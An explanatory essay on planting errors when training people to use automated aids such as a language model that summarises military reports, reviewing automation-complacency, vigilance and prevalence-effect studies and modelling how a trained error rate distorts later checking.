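# Error-injection rates in training people to rely on AI, and the base-rate distortion they create

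## Why trainers plant errors, and what could go wrong

Error injection is the practice of deliberately showing wrong outputs to people training to use an automated aid, so that they learn to check. An automated aid is any system that gives its user an alert, a diagnosis, a recommendation or a draft, from a fire alarm to a language model. Trainers plant errors because a good aid rarely fails, so trainees may see no failures in a short course that shows only its ordinary output. But trainees who see the aid fail often in class may conclude that it also fails often elsewhere, and may then check or reject its output more than its reliability warrants.

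In an invented example, a staff officer in a brigade headquarters uses a language model to summarise incoming reports. We assume that 2% of the summaries contain a serious error, meaning one that could change a decision, such as listing a closed bridge as open or omitting a warning about a supply route. Comparing a summary with its report takes five minutes. A real officer would seldom know the error rate, because it is hard to establish for a language model.

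Military colleges already teach people to use AI. Hauck (2026) reports in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* that 130 students at the US Army college took a new 48-hour elective on AI in 2026, and that nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience of using AI in operations. In *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025), an instructor named Becker tells leaders to be on guard for false conclusions and to learn how much to trust AI.

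### How long a trainee waits for an error

If 2% of summaries contain an error and errors occur independently, the chance that *n* summaries are all correct is 0.98 to the power *n*. A trainee therefore needs to review 149 summaries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At five minutes each, this takes 12 hours and 25 minutes, about a quarter of the elective that Hauck describes, and the trainee would spend nearly all of that time checking correct summaries. If trainers make one summary in five wrong, the trainee needs only 14 summaries, or 70 minutes, for the same chance.

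| | 2% of summaries wrong | 20% of summaries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries needed for a 95% chance of at least one error | 149 (12 h 25 min) | 14 (1 h 10 min) |
| Summaries needed for a 95% chance of at least two errors | 236 (19 h 40 min) | 22 (1 h 50 min) |
| Chance of meeting at least one error in 14 summaries | 25% | 96% |

The bottom row implies that if 130 students each checked 14 unaltered summaries, about 32 would meet an error and the other 98 would never see the model fail.

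These figures also understate the wait under natural exposure, because they count an error as met even if the trainee reads past it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of language-model judges that rate teaching videos, experts who verified the ratings caught only 44% of the planted errors. At that catch rate, and with nobody to point out the misses, the wait for a first *noticed* error grows from 149 summaries to 339, or more than 28 hours. The true wait could well be longer, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and planted errors were common in *EduPanel*, accounting for about a quarter of the ratings the experts verified. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people did a visual search task with a mock AI that drew a box around the supposed target. When the box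 marked the wrong item, they could see the mistake just by looking inside it, yet they overlooked more of these mistakes with an aid that was right 95% of the time than with one that was right half the time.

Planting errors means trainees encounter them sooner, and because trainers know where the errors are, they can show trainees what they missed. The officer would eventually encounter errors in daily work too, but those errors go into real orders and nobody points them out.

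An injected error rate of 20% is ordinary in this research. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had an alarm system miss two of ten faults during training. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which (22%) contained errors. But the purpose there was to measure how well doctors catch errors, which requires several errors per doctor whatever the true rate is.

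In some teaching material, every example is faulty. In the *week 1 handouts* for a Marine-themed AI course, posted on an individual's website, students mark up three AI-written staff documents, all of which contain errors. One cites a Marine Corps message that does not exist, and another sets out a check-in procedure with no medical or dental step. The handouts describe the errors in the first document as "organic", meaning that the model made them itself. Trainers who select real failures still raise the share of failures in the lesson, as trainers who invent them do, so the effect on a trainee's sense of how often AI fails is the same. Both practices count here as planting.

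An easier alternative to planting errors is to tell trainees that the model makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that this warning can reduce the harm biased AI advice does to people's own judgements, and a trainer who knows the true error rate can include it. But Bahner and colleagues warned all their trainees, and those who had also experienced missed alarms still monitored the system more closely afterwards than those who had only been warned. If that result holds generally, a warning does not replace experiencing errors during training.

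### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The *injected rate* is the share of an aid's outputs in training that are planted errors, which is 20% in the example. The *operational rate* is the share that are wrong in real use, which is 2%. The *expected rate* is the share that a user believes to be wrong, which may differ from both. If the trainers plant errors in a fifth of the summaries and leave the rest as the model wrote them, 2% of the rest will also be wrong, so the total error rate in training will be 21.6%.

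*Base-rate distortion* is the gap between the error rate a person expects and the operational rate that comes from training at a different rate. If 2% of summaries are wrong in operation, an officer who finishes the course expecting 20% to be wrong has a distortion of 18 percentage points. Another officer who finishes the same course expecting 5% has a distortion of 3 points.

People can also misjudge an AI's accuracy without having been trained at a different error rate. At the end of one of their experiments, Matzen and colleagues asked 208 participants how often the mock AI had been right. The participants had just used it on 120 images and had not been trained at any other rate, yet only 68 judged its accuracy correctly, while 42 rated it too high and 98 too low. Some imprecision was inevitable because they chose from a list in steps of ten points and had no feedback on their answers.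 A trainer who finds that graduates overestimate a model's error rate therefore cannot attribute the overestimate to planted errors without a comparison group that saw none.

People who expect fewer errors from an aid seem to catch fewer of them. Among participants whose aid was right only half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overestimating an aid may lead people to search less, but missing its errors will also lead them to overestimate it.

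### Too little checking and too much

*Complacency* means checking an aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. They note that the third element is a problem because it is somewhat circular to infer complacency only once an error has slipped through, and that some researchers prefer to compare a person's checking with an optimal rate. By that standard, an officer who forwards every summary of enemy positions without opening any reports is complacent even in a week when all the summaries are right. The same habit might be sensible for summaries of canteen stock, where errors matter less.

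The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it, so it would be a mistake to blame laziness or inexperience. Practice with a reliable aid gives people few errors to find.

Complacency can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert. For example, the officer relies on the model to flag any report of movement near the supply route, but the summary leaves one out and nobody acts. A *commission error* is following wrong advice from the aid, as when the officer sends a convoy to the bridge that the summary wrongly lists as open. Bahner and colleagues distinguish an aid's alarm function from its recommendations, which a control room displays separately. A language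 model's summary combines the two in one paragraph, so the officer has to check what is there and also think about what might be missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's study caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. According to the summary on epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three quarters of the doctors judged the drafts safe.

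People can also spot an error and still not handle it properly. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings at similar rates, in 21% of cases after a planted error and 17% after a correct output. An officer may likewise doubt a summary and forward it anyway.

*Excessive distrust* means checking or rejecting an aid's output so much that results are worse than they would be with less suspicion. The officer might reread every report in full and send up the evening brief two hours late, or "correct" a grid reference that was right. Researchers often call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse, the terms used in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists distrust after past errors as one source of under-reliance, and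 trainers who plant errors expose trainees to such errors.

### Telling wrong from right, and being ready to say so

People can check more without checking better. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the detection of bad AI outputs. The theory separates *sensitivity* from *criterion*, both of which affect how many errors a person catches. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. An officer who knows the road network has more of it, because a false claim about a bridge looks odd to someone who drove over it last week. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before calling an output wrong. An officer with a low criterion queries a summary over one strange place name, while an officer with a high criterion waits for a clear contradiction.

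Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a person flags and *F* the share of right outputs that the person flags by mistake, and let *Z* convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A higher *c* means that the person demands more evidence before objecting. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. This gives a *d′* of 1.13 and a *c* of 0.72, which means they were fairly reluctant to object.

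If a staff officer with those same figures takes a course that lowers the criterion to zero without improving sensitivity, the officer will catch 71% of the errors instead of 44%, but will also flag 29% of the sound summaries instead of 10%. In 1,000 summaries at the operational rate of 2%, that means five or six more errors caught and about 180 more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error and each false alarm does, but a trainer who counts only the caught errors will miss the increase in false alarms. The criterion could plausibly move without a change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme ran through a set of words, and those who received AI recommendations required less evidence than those who worked unaided, with no significant difference in sensitivity between the groups.

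*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists prior beliefs, experience and the perceived harm from errors among the factors that shape how an overseer interprets a cue. For example, an officer who expects one summary in five to be wrong has reason to object on weaker evidence than an officer who expects one in fifty.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about planted errors rests on five claims:

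1. Meeting an aid's failures reduces complacency.
2. People learn from training how often the aid fails.
3. Whatever rate they have learned, they carry it into routine use.
4. An expected rate that is too high does harm there.
5. People who expect planted errors behave differently from people who do not.

Each of these five claims can be false while the other four are true. If encountering failures does not reduce complacency, trainers have no reason to plant errors. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency that produces omission and commission errors.

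A high injected rate does harm only if the officer learns the rate, keeps believing it on the job, and as a result checks more than the work justifies. The officer may remember the false bridge for years without knowing whether such errors appeared in one summary out of five or one out of fifty. Or the officer may learn the 20% rate but drop it after two weeks of sound summaries, or never apply it outside the classroom. Even an officer who goes on believing in 20% may do no damage if the reports are short and the evening is quiet, or if a single missed error would be so serious that heavy checking is right even at 2%.

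*Test expectancy*, a trainee's belief that trainers have planted errors and are scoring detection, complicates both the case for planting errors and the concern about distortion. An officer who knows that the instructor has hidden mistakes will hunt for them, so the catch rate in class may be a poor guide to the catch rate on the job. The same officer may also attribute the mistakes to the instructor and leave with no new opinion of the model. That would prevent the distortion, but it might well also keep the officer from learning what the exercise was meant to teach.

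## What meeting a failure does to checking

The case for planting errors rests on the claim that people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this claim in experiments published between 2006 and 2012. They told participants that the aid could fail, and some participants also saw it fail. Most of the experiments therefore compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience, which is the choice a trainer faces when deciding whether to plant errors.

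### The life-support task

Each participant supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Its five subsystems automatically kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within a target range until a valve leaked or jammed or a sensor broke. The aid then normally sounded an alarm and named the fault, and in most versions it also listed the steps for dealing with it. The participant had to decide whether to accept the diagnosis and send the matching repair order. A wrong order left the fault in place. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking the aid took attention away from those tasks.

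The screen hid the readings that could expose a mistake by the aid. Participants had to click to see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of the past few minutes, and each reading disappeared after ten seconds. The psychologists logged these clicks so they could measure checking directly, without asking people how much they trusted the aid or waiting for an error to slip through. Bahner and colleagues counted clicks in the two minutes before each fault to see how closely people watched the cabin while the aid reported nothing wrong. They measured how well people checked a diagnosis by the share of relevant readings each person opened before sending the repair order. The equivalent for the staff officer would be a record of which reports he or she opened before forwarding a summary.

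On the measure for diagnoses, someone who opens every relevant reading every time scores 100%, however much effort that takes and even if the aid is never wrong. The measure can therefore show too little checking but never too much, and a higher score is an improvement only if people also make fewer errors.

### A warning compared with two missed alarms

In the earliest experiments, published in 2006 and 2008, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice, while others heard only that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. Even so, about a fifth of the 24 participants in the 2008 experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

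Bahner and colleagues then tried the other kind of failure, in which the aid raises no alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them the aid detected all ten practice faults, and for the other half it missed two. To make sure the students noticed these misses, the experimenters had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice unit.

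The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. During the first nine, students who had seen the aid miss faults in practice made about 19 clicks a minute while the aid was reporting no fault, compared with about 14 for students who had only received the warning. The gap showed no sign of closing over those nine faults.

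The extra watching helped students notice the tenth fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice it before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses. The difference is large but involves few people, since the percentages fit eight students out of ten and two out of eleven.

By the thirteenth fault the difference had almost gone. The experienced group's miss rate was again 18.2%, while the warned group's had fallen to 22.2%. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had from two misses in practice. The benefit of the training therefore came at the first real failure, which the trained students were ready for and most of the others were not. That makes the training worthwhile when a first failure can have serious consequences, such as sending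 a convoy to a closed bridge.

The warned students may also have learned quickly because conditions in the cabin kept getting worse when nobody dealt with a fault, which made failures hard to ignore for long. A staff officer may never hear about a bad summary, so the officer would not necessarily learn from one failure on the job what the students learned from the tenth fault. Bahner and colleagues also gave feedback during practice, so their result does not show what effect the planted failures would have had without it.

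In another of the Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues told 42 students that their aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one. The warning alone did not stop 18 of the 42 students from following the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of 14 students who worked without an aid identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

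The experiments show that experiencing failures can add something to a warning, but they don't show that warnings are useless. They cannot show how much worse people would have done without the warning, because they had no group that received neither a warning nor experience of failures.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start

Two failures in ten faults is a high rate. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported the effect of a single failure, and the 2012 article describes the same experiment more fully. The 88 participants were again engineering students. They practised managing faults by hand, took a 45-minute test of that skill and tried out the aid, which made no mistakes during the trial. They too were warned that it was imperfect.

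When the experimental session began, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half the students. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by another wrong one. For the other half, the wrong diagnosis at the end was the first they had seen. To keep students from guessing when the session would end, the experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks. It actually lasted one block for some and four for others.

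Nine of the 44 students who had met no earlier failure (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had met one (4.5%). The difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and would have missed it if one more student in the group that had met a failure had accepted the diagnosis.

The breakdown by length of session makes the result look less secure still:

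| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit appeared in the short session. After twenty correct diagnoses, the comparison was three people against two, which is almost no evidence either way. The early failure may have lost some of its effect by then, or the difference between the columns may be chance. The overall number of errors did not depend significantly on how many correct diagnoses came before.

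The click records give better evidence that the effect lasted. Over the long session, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, and the others opened 92.0%, so the first group skipped about one necessary reading in 38 and the second about one in 12. The difference persisted through all twenty correct diagnoses. Although the first group checked more thoroughly, Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two groups took to accept or reject a diagnosis.

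Trust fell sharply after the early failure and had not recovered after five correct diagnoses. It then rose slowly, and the researchers estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Checking stayed high while trust was recovering. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that the lesson had worn off when the trainees were still checking as carefully as before.

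Reichenbach and colleagues explain these results with two feedback loops. When an aid gives good advice, people trust it more and check it less. If nothing goes wrong as a result, the saved effort reinforces the habit, and they check still less. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one than a success. This account fits the trust ratings well but the checking less well, because students who had met no failure did not check significantly less as the session went on. They checked somewhat less than the others from the first block and stayed at that level.

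Checking in this task also took little time. In the group's other experiment, students whose aid carried out the repairs itself took about 21 seconds on average from the alarm to the correct repair order, including any checking. The staff officer needs five minutes for each summary. Even within the simulation, people checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that required two readings, and 91.1% for faults that also required them to try out an intervention in the system. An early failure might lead an officer to keep opening reports through twenty sound summaries, which would take an hour and forty minutes, but an experiment where checks take seconds is weak evidence that it would.

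### Checking without taking anything in

Eighteen students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Eleven of them had opened every reading that contradicted it, so their checking was perfect by the click measure.

Click timings showed that students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer on each reading when the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed it had looked at the readings without attending to what they saw, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

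They tested this suspicion in the experiment with 88 students by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asking what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened everything, but four of these could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings they had checked.

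Four people are too few to show how common the effect is, and answers to a question asked after the decision may reflect poor memory as well as poor attention. The finding still matters for designing courses around checking, because an officer can open the original report and scroll to the end without noticing that it says the bridge is closed. Software that counts opened reports would count that as a complete check. Trainers who want to know whether planted errors have improved checking need to ask officers what the report said or see whether they catch the error.

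These experiments are consistent with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review in the same year as the experiment with the early wrong diagnosis. In that experiment and the ones with missed alarms, some people still made errors after meeting failures, though meeting them reduced the number of errors in some conditions. A trainer can still think planted errors worthwhile, even if some trainees remain prone to the bias.

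### A failure teaches most about its own kind

The missed alarms in Bahner and colleagues' experiment made students watch the cabin more closely, but had no visible effect on how they treated diagnoses. Students in both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, at almost the same rate in both groups.

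By that point in the test, every participant had seen the aid miss two faults, and the students in the experienced group had seen two more misses in practice. Even so, about three quarters of participants accepted the next diagnosis, which was wrong. They seem to have concluded that the alarm was unreliable without drawing any conclusion about the diagnoses.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had been checking thoroughly from the start, opening 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for the students who followed it. The two groups did not differ in how closely they had watched for missed alarms, so checking diagnoses and watching for missed alarms appear to be separate habits.

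The group's 2006 experiment found the same pattern in reverse. Trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong. Bahner and colleagues caution that this finding came from an exploratory analysis and conflicts with Muir and Moray's 1996 report that distrust of one function of a system spreads to others. A sample of 23 is also a poor basis for ruling out an effect, because it could easily miss a moderate spread from alarms to diagnoses.

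A later experiment outside the Berlin series makes the pattern more credible and adds a delay between training and testing. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. The automation worked perfectly for some, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with a system that produced both a misdiagnosis and a miss. People who had trained with misses showed a very strong bias towards the automation when it misdiagnosed a fault, so their training seems to have given them little protection against wrong advice. Training had also left the three groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test, which bears on how long a learned error rate lasts.

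Wrong advice also did more harm than missing advice in that experiment. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) found the same in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, with a design that separated the two failures more cleanly. They let people get used to an aid that was always right, then made it either give wrong advice or stop giving advice. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more. When the advice disappeared, people took longer and lost some accuracy, but they could at least see that it was gone. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier comparisons had mixed up the type of failure with how much people expected it.

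A course whose planted errors are all missing items may therefore leave trainees unprepared for the kind of failure that did more harm in these experiments. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of the aid and the ways each function can fail.

Their advice is harder to apply to a language model, whose summaries mix the two functions. Specificity could still arise from the way people check. Someone trained only on false statements could become quick and careful at checking each line of a summary against the report, yet never read the report for anything the summary left out. But an officer who sees the model make up a claim that a bridge is open might come to doubt everything it writes, as Muir and Moray's result would suggest. The Berlin experiments don't show which is more likely, since the students could easily tell which function had failed.

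### Failures compared with no failures

All the training comparisons above are between people who met failures and people who met none. They somewhat support the claim that meeting a failure increases checking, at least for failures of the same kind. They do not show how many failures trainees need to meet, or what happens when training contains many more failures than later use.

In the experiment with missed alarms, the aid failed on two of ten faults in practice (20%) and three of 14 in the test (21%). A student who left practice expecting the aid to fail on one fault in five would have been almost exactly right, so the experiment could not show base-rate distortion. The students' extra clicks were a reasonable response to an aid that failed that often. If the aid had failed on only one of 50 faults in the test, the same clicks might have looked excessive, particularly if they had made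 the students do worse on the other tasks.

The experiment with the early wrong diagnosis comes a little closer to varying the rate. Before the final failure, some of the experienced students had seen the aid fail once in six faults and others once in 21. Two students in the second group then followed the wrong diagnosis, and none in the first did. But the second group had also gone longer since the earlier failure, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rate from the effect of time, and a difference of two people is weak evidence anyway. The experiment does suggest that one failure can be enough to change how people check.

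To isolate the effect of the injected rate, an experimenter would have to train groups at, say, 2%, 10% and 20%, give them all the same feedback, and then test them with an aid that fails 2% of the time. The test would also have to measure the downsides of checking, so that a group scored lower for rejecting sound diagnoses, neglecting the minute-by-minute readings or responding late to faults, even if it caught many failures.

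The participants and the timescale also limit the results. The Berlin participants were engineering students with no experience of the task, and the critical comparisons depended on a handful of them. Manzey and colleagues consider such students fairly similar to the people who operate real control systems, but they acknowledge that habits which normally take months or years to form had to form within hours in their laboratory. Their longest run of correct diagnoses was twenty. If an officer's model makes a serious error in 2% of summaries, the chance that the next twenty will all be correct is about two in three at any given point, and the officer will sometimes see well over a hundred correct summaries in a row.

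## How a training rate becomes an expectation

In 1964 the psychologists Colquhoun and Baddeley ran an experiment on vigilance, which means watching for rare events over a long period. They gave four groups a practice session and then a long test, with signals making up either 18% or 2% of the events in each session. Two groups met the same rate both times, and the other two switched rates for the test. This design allowed a comparison between groups trained at different rates but tested at the same one, which the Berlin studies did not do with failure rates. The 1964 rates happen to be close to the staff officer's 20% in class and 2% on the job. But the participants looked for targets themselves, without an aid, so a signal in their task is only a stand-in for a wrong summary.

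*Influence of signal probability during pretraining on vigilance decrement* (Colquhoun and Baddeley, 1967) followed this up. Together, the two studies covered a visual and an auditory task, and *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) reviews both. People who had practised with a signal rate of 18% detected more signals in the test than those who had practised with 2%. Detection fell most during the test in the two groups whose signal rate had changed between practice and test, including the group that went from 18% to 2%.

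That group most closely resembles an officer who has just finished a course with planted errors. Its members seem to have learned a signal rate in practice and expected the same rate in the test, then stopped expecting it as signals failed to appear. If so, the studies support the second and third premises, but they also suggest that the expectation starts to fade within a single session.

The group that went from 2% to 18% fits the expectation account less well. As its members learned how common signals were, they should have become more willing to report them, but their detection also fell. Reece describes Baker's 1963 proposal that people who miss a signal come to think signals are rarer than they are, become less willing to report them, and so miss more. But expectation cannot fully explain the decline, because a short rest restores detection without giving people any information about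 the rate. In Reece's own experiment, changing the rate between sessions had no significant effect, though her groups had only four people each.

It is also unclear how well results from watching lights and listening to tones apply to reading. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, note that vigilance studies with symbolic material have had very inconsistent results. In their study, participants judged the average of four three-digit readings. Over the session, participants' attention lapsed more often, and when they guessed, they became less likely to say a signal was present, but these changes had little effect on their answers.

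### Why people miss rare targets

A higher detection rate after practice with signals on 18% of events could mean that people had become better at spotting signals or just readier to report them. *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (Baddeley and Colquhoun, 1969) tested separate groups on a 40-minute visual task with signals on 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of events. Detections rose with the signal rate, but so did false reports. The analysis suggested that the rate affected how readily people reported a signal (their criterion), not how well they could distinguish signals from other events (their sensitivity).

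When people's beliefs about the error rate change, it is reasonable for them to change their criterion, which can change what they catch. If an officer only wants to be right as often as possible, and believes that a share *p* of summaries is wrong, the officer should object when the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a wrong summary as from a right one. That threshold is 4 if the officer expects 20% of summaries to be wrong and 49 if the officer expects 2%. With the sensitivity of the *EduPanel* experts, the first officer would catch about a quarter of the errors and the second about one in 500. The formula leaves out how much worse it is to miss a closed bridge than to query a sound summary, so it isn't suitable for setting policy.

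Visual search shows the same pattern, known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in 2005, using a simulated baggage check. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Search is probably a better comparison for the officer than vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance signals are brief, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A report also stays in view until the officer moves on.

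*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account of the effect that has two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and how long they search before giving up. For the officer, these would be how odd a claim must look before they count it as an error, and how much of the report they read before passing the summary.

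Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a medium rate of targets (40% to 60%) against a low one (1% to 30%, but mostly 2% to 5%). People's criterion for reporting a target was stricter at the low rate, by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not differ reliably (average difference 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional searchers, such as radiologists, did not differ reliably from novices in either respect.

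The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects also lacked the data needed for the analysis. The shift grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points between the two rates, but that figure can't safely be used to predict the effect of moving from 20% to 2%, because the gaps in the data ran from 25 to 48 points and always started from around 50%.

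Mind wandering, rather than expectation, may be the main reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, which studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, an officer could know the error rate exactly and still miss errors after an hour of correct summaries.

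Some experiments changed how common people believed targets were without changing how often targets appeared. Caruso and colleagues describe one in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. These people became more willing to report targets and detected more of them. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a mammogram task, and people became so willing to report cancers that the usual prevalence effect reversed. These results suggest that expectation is at least part of the cause. Planting errors in training has a similar effect, because people come to believe that errors are more common than they are and object more often.

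### Feedback teaches the rate

People can learn a rate only if they find out which outputs were wrong. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shift was nearly one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial than with none, though the interval for that difference was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Feedback after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication. Caruso and colleagues also cite a face-matching study by Papesh and colleagues in which the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. That task is fairly close to the officer's, since both involve comparing two things to find a mismatch.

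Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which Levari and colleagues showed people single dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, and participants never learned whether they had answered correctly. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

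Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can monitor either their answers or their mistakes. Someone without feedback may notice that they are saying "no" more and more often, and compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful cases. Someone with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and compensate by saying "yes" less often.

They tested this idea online with colored dots, half of which were blue in the first 200 trials and 10% in the next 400. Each of the 51 people in the analysis did the task once with feedback and once without. As blue dots became rare, people became stricter about what they called blue if they were getting feedback and looser if they were not. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, only people who had not yet done the feedback version became looser.

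The order of the two versions gives some direct evidence for the third premise. People who did the feedback version first finished it with 400 trials in which 10% of the items were targets. When they began the other version, half the items were targets again, but they kept the strict criterion they had learned at 10%, with no feedback to correct it. The carry-over lasted only within one sitting, and it ran from rare targets to common ones. Planted errors would have to work in the other direction, from common to rare, as short bursts of frequent targets with feedback do. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues used such bursts to remedy misses, but that false alarms increased.

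An officer can get feedback on every summary in class but seldom gets it on the job. The officer could therefore learn quickly to expect a 20% error rate and then have little feedback to correct that expectation.

The officer's standard for a serious error might also drift. Everyone would agree that listing a closed bridge as open is serious, but people could disagree about whether a missing unit name could change a decision. After weeks of nearly faultless summaries, an officer who expects one in five to be wrong might start to count such omissions as serious, and so keep finding about as many errors as in class. This extrapolates from experiments in which people judged dots and faces. In two applied search tasks that Caruso and colleagues cite, spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed the strictness but did not reliably produce a looser standard.

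### How long 20% would last under ideal learning

A simple Bayesian model gives a benchmark for how fast an officer could unlearn the training rate. The model treats the officer's belief as a running count of wrong and right outputs. It starts from a uniform prior, which means that before the course the officer considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. In the arithmetic, this amounts to one imaginary wrong output and one imaginary right one. After a course with 20 errors in 100 summaries, the expected rate is

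(1 + 20) / (2 + 100) = 20.6%

If 2% of summaries are wrong on the job, the expected rate after *n* more summaries is, on average,

(21 + 0.02*n*) / (102 + *n*)

The officer's expected error rate falls to 10% after 135 summaries, 5% after 530 and 3% after about 1,800. At five minutes per summary, it would take about 44 hours of checking to reach 5% and about 150 hours to reach 3%.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The officer believes the summaries in class and on the job come from the same source, so that one is evidence about the other. Errors are independent, and the true error rate never changes. The officer remembers every output, gives each the same weight, and learns whether each summary was right.

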